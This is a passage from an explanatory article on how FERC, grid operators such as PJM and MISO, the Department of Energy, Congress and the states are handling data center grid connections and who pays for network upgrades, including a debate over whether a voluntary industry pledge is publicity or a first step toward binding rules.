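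In October 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright asked FERC for a national rule requiring customers of 20 MW or more to pay 100 percent of the cost of network upgrades. FERC instead chose separate orders for each region, but kept his proposal open for possible later action. Howland (2026) reported in *FERC fails to shield PJM consumers from data center transmission costs* that consumer advocates from five states complained that the PJM order did not settle who pays for network upgrades.

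#### What the grid operators proposed

PJM separately planned to cut off power during shortages to large customers that had not brought new generation to match their demand, which would have given data centers a strong reason to keep the pledge's first commitment. But FERC rejected most of the plan in October because it intruded on the states' authority and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland (2026) in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*.

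In a rare filing at FERC the same month, the Department of Energy urged continuous tracking of whether each project opens, shrinks or falls through (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). This could help assign the cost of new generation to the customers responsible for it. It would be especially useful in PJM, where unbuilt data centers account for most of the recent cost that the market monitor attributes to data centers.

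Major grid operators filed their proposals on 16 November. Patel (2026) counted five operators with proposals in *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*. FERC had allowed operators to request a pause of up to 90 days, and they probably used all of it, since the filing date is about as late as the pause would permit. PJM proposed to study large customers and new power plants together in a single one-year review, according to Howland (2026) in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*. Others focused on flexible demand, rules for customers that bring their own capacity, and more transparent costs.

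MISO, which runs the grid in much of the Midwest and part of the South, had already proposed a faster study process in October. MISO would take 120 days to study a customer larger than 200 MW together with new generation in the same zone, according to Howland (2026) in *MISO proposes fast-track large load, generation study process*. Faster studies could help new plants open in time to meet a data center's demand, but they don't determine who pays for the plants.

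The proposals won't bind anyone until FERC accepts them or writes its own. Commissioner David LaCerte said in June that FERC would dictate solutions if the grid operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*). FERC also set a date from which it can order refunds, so customers could recover at least some of what they overpay while it decides.

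### Publicity or a first step?

Critics see the pledge as publicity that makes it easier to avoid mandatory rules. Heinrich told the Senate that Congress should pass "real legislation, with real teeth" instead of voluntary pledges and suggestions to states. The Senate debate gives this view some support, because Republicans who praised the pledge's aims offered states a standard they could reject, and one of them blocked the mandatory alternative.

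Supporters say the pledge prepares the way for binding rules. Evans said his bill "codifies" it, according to Broadband Breakfast, and nearly the whole House voted for a bill that builds on it. Ohio's regulators also cited the pledge in support of an order that binds a utility.

The dates support only part of this argument. Evans introduced his bill three months after the technology companies signed, so the March pledge may well have influenced it. But the utilities joined the pledge two days after the committee approved the bill, and FERC's work began with Wright's request in October 2025, before the pledge existed. States were also acting on their own. The research firm ClearView Energy Partners said that H.R. 9340 would "largely reinforce" the spread of large-load tariffs, according to Howland (2026) in *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts*.

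Nick Zenkin, an analyst at Latitude Media's research arm, told Latitude Media that real enforcement could come from FERC or Congress. Abe Silverman of Johns Hopkins expects more from state leaders than from Congress, but he says no state can fully protect itself from higher market prices. A state can make its utility bill a data center for a new substation, but it can't stop a data center in a neighboring state from raising the price at PJM's next auction.
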